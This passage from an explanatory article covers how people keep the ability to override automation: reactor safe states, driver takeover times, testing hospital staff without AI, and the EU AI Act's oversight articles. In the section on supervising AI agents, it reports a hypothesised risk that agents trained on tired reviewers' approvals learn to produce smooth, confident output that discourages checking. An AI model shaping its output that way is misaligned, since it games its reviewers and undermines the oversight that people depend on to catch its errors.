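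If operators had to enter their own figure before seeing each of the advisor's 288 daily recommendations, at 30 seconds each, it would take almost two and a half hours a day, and they would probably start entering figures without thinking. Asking for a figure on a random tenth of recommendations would take about 14 minutes a day. That might be enough to maintain practice, but operators would still see the advice first on the other nine-tenths.

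### Automatic safe states

Even an alert and skilled operator needs enough time to override. A machine can provide that time by putting the process into a safe state, where it can remain without anyone acting. This follows Bainbridge's advice to match the response to how fast a failure develops.

Nuclear designers in several countries use a rule of thumb that nobody should need to act in the first 30 minutes after a fault, because automatic systems shut down the reactor and cool it. The manual operators Bainbridge described gave themselves about that long to build up a picture of the process.

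Cars allow much less time. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can steer themselves on motorways without the driver watching the road. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it must normally give them at least ten seconds before it starts to slow to a stop by itself. Most drivers can put their hands on the wheel in ten seconds, but the drivers in Merat and colleagues' experiment needed much longer to steer steadily again. The automatic stop is therefore most useful when the driver doesn't respond at all, and less useful when the driver takes over quickly but steers badly.

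At the chemical reactor, the equivalent would be to stop the feed and keep cooling. In the earlier example, 4 kg of unreacted ingredient collected every minute and the jacket could handle 80 kg. A device that estimates the unreacted amount could stop the feed at 40 kg, after ten minutes. The amount would then stop growing, and the operator would no longer be under time pressure. They would still have to know not to restart the stirrer at full speed.

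The device would sometimes stop a healthy batch. If the plant runs 1,000 batches a year, the coupling slips once in five years, and the device stops one healthy batch in 500, there will be ten false stops for every real one. That is probably worthwhile if a false stop only delays the batch and the alternative is a burst tank. But operators might learn that a stop is usually false, as Enbridge's control room had learned about leak alarms, and restart the feed.

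A safe state also needs somebody to have foreseen the problem, and some processes, such as flying an airliner, don't have one.

### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

Most of what an AI agent does is digital, so it can often wait safely for a person's approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment. But people who have to approve too many steps stop reading the requests, so the pause by itself may add very little protection.

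Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies for the loss of the ability to override, drawing on research in automation, psychology and interface design. Their position paper contains no experiments, so the evidence for each proposal comes from other work or does not exist yet.

| Proposal | What it should help with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person records their own view before seeing the agent's | Independent judgement | Experiments with other kinds of advisor, with mixed results |
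| The organisation plants known errors in the agent's output | Noticing | Laboratory searches and simulators |
| People alternate between assisted and unassisted work | Noticing and skill | The 1996 flight-simulator experiment |
| Software tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake | Detecting that a reviewer has stopped checking | New proposal, untested |
| Software tracks whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | Detecting that the agent is adapting to weak checking | New proposal, untested |

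The last proposal addresses a problem that autopilots don't have. Developers often train agents on people's reactions to the agents' work. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, and developers count the approvals as successes, training could reward the agent for smooth summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to compare approvals with separate measures of how carefully people reviewed the work. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

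Other proposals concern which decisions should reach a person. An organisation could limit what the agent may do without permission, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related changes so that a reviewer can see how they fit together. This should reduce the number of approvals, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and the worst errors may come from actions judged to be harmless.

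Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether reviewers want to do the job well. They recommend that nobody oversee work they benefit from approving, and that managers drop output targets. These changes need no new technology, but the organisation gives up some of the speed it bought the agent for. At the reactor, it would help if the shift manager promised in advance not to blame an operator who stopped the feed for a good reason but turned out to be wrong.

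Monitoring reviewers can create two problems. An employer could use data on how long people take over each approval to judge their performance, and reviewers who knew this might leave the page open for longer without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest no full solution. Planting errors makes it harder for reviewers to fake attention, because they have to find the error to pass.

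### Testing people without the machine

Organisations can adopt many of these measures without learning whether their staff could still do the work alone. To find out, they have to test people with the machine switched off.

Some professions already test their members' skills. Employers must provide accelerated retraining for reactor operators who do badly in evaluations. Britain's breast-screening service runs a scheme called PERFORMS, in which readers regularly examine sets of 60 difficult cases whose correct answers the organisers know. A hospital could use similar sets to track how well doctors perform unaided before and after it introduces AI.

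These tests measure what people can do when they are trying, but not how well they check the thousandth routine case, because anyone taking a test expects to find something. The radiologists in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's study missed far more cancers in ordinary screening than in a separate test set. An organisation would need both unaided tests and errors planted in routine work to find out whether its staff still had the skill and were using it.

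Test results for individuals are also imprecise. Suppose each doctor examines 30 recorded cases that contain a polyp and finds the polyp in 80% of them. Chance could raise or lower that score by about 14 percentage points, so one test could easily miss a six-point decline. With 20 doctors, the average would be accurate to about three points if their results varied independently. A hospital could therefore detect deskilling in a department long before it could tell which doctors needed practice.

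Gan and Gan argue that such a test should concern a specific kind of error. An organisation might employ many reviewers with the right certificates and still have nobody who can detect the error that matters. They also want organisations to record how fast performance declines and how long retraining takes to work.

### What hospitals do now

Hospitals have begun to respond, although published accounts describe more advice than testing. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that they are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the American hospital group Banner Health requires every AI tool to pass a review before it reaches trainees.

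Medical schools mostly tell students to decide first. In AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a biochemist at the University of Georgia describes guidance that students should think for themselves before they check AI. A professor at George Washington University sometimes makes students solve problems with their laptops closed. At the University of Missouri, students might have to work out which parts of a model's answer are accurate and which are made up. That exercise gives them direct practice in checking, like the training with wrong diagnoses that Bahner's group tested.

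Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggested to AAMCNews that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. This would be convenient because the tool already has the cases and the doctor's responses to them. It would also put the company that sells the tool in charge of measuring whether the tool makes doctors worse, so a hospital would want somebody else to review the results.

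Wachter doesn't think every lost skill is a problem, and points out that he can no longer read a map. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, makes a similar argument in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). Chehade once worried that surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

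This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but surgeons could let that one go because the new technology also handled many of the emergencies that used to require it. A hospital that lets its doctors lose the ability to find polyps unaided needs another way to find them when the software is down or wrong. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same meeting that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, which suggests that many hospitals don't yet have a substitute.

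### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the design of the system. Developers must make it possible for the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
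- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because an operator who has to wake a manager before stopping the feed may wait until morning.

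The two articles touch on nearly everything a person needs to override a system, but they set no level of performance. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. It has no equivalent of the seven shifts a quarter or the annual operating test required of reactor operators. A hospital could train its doctors once, when the software arrives, and reasonably believe that it had complied.

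The duty concerning overreliance is also weaker than it sounds. It requires developers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even though they had taken a course on AI.

The Act's original start date for these duties was 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
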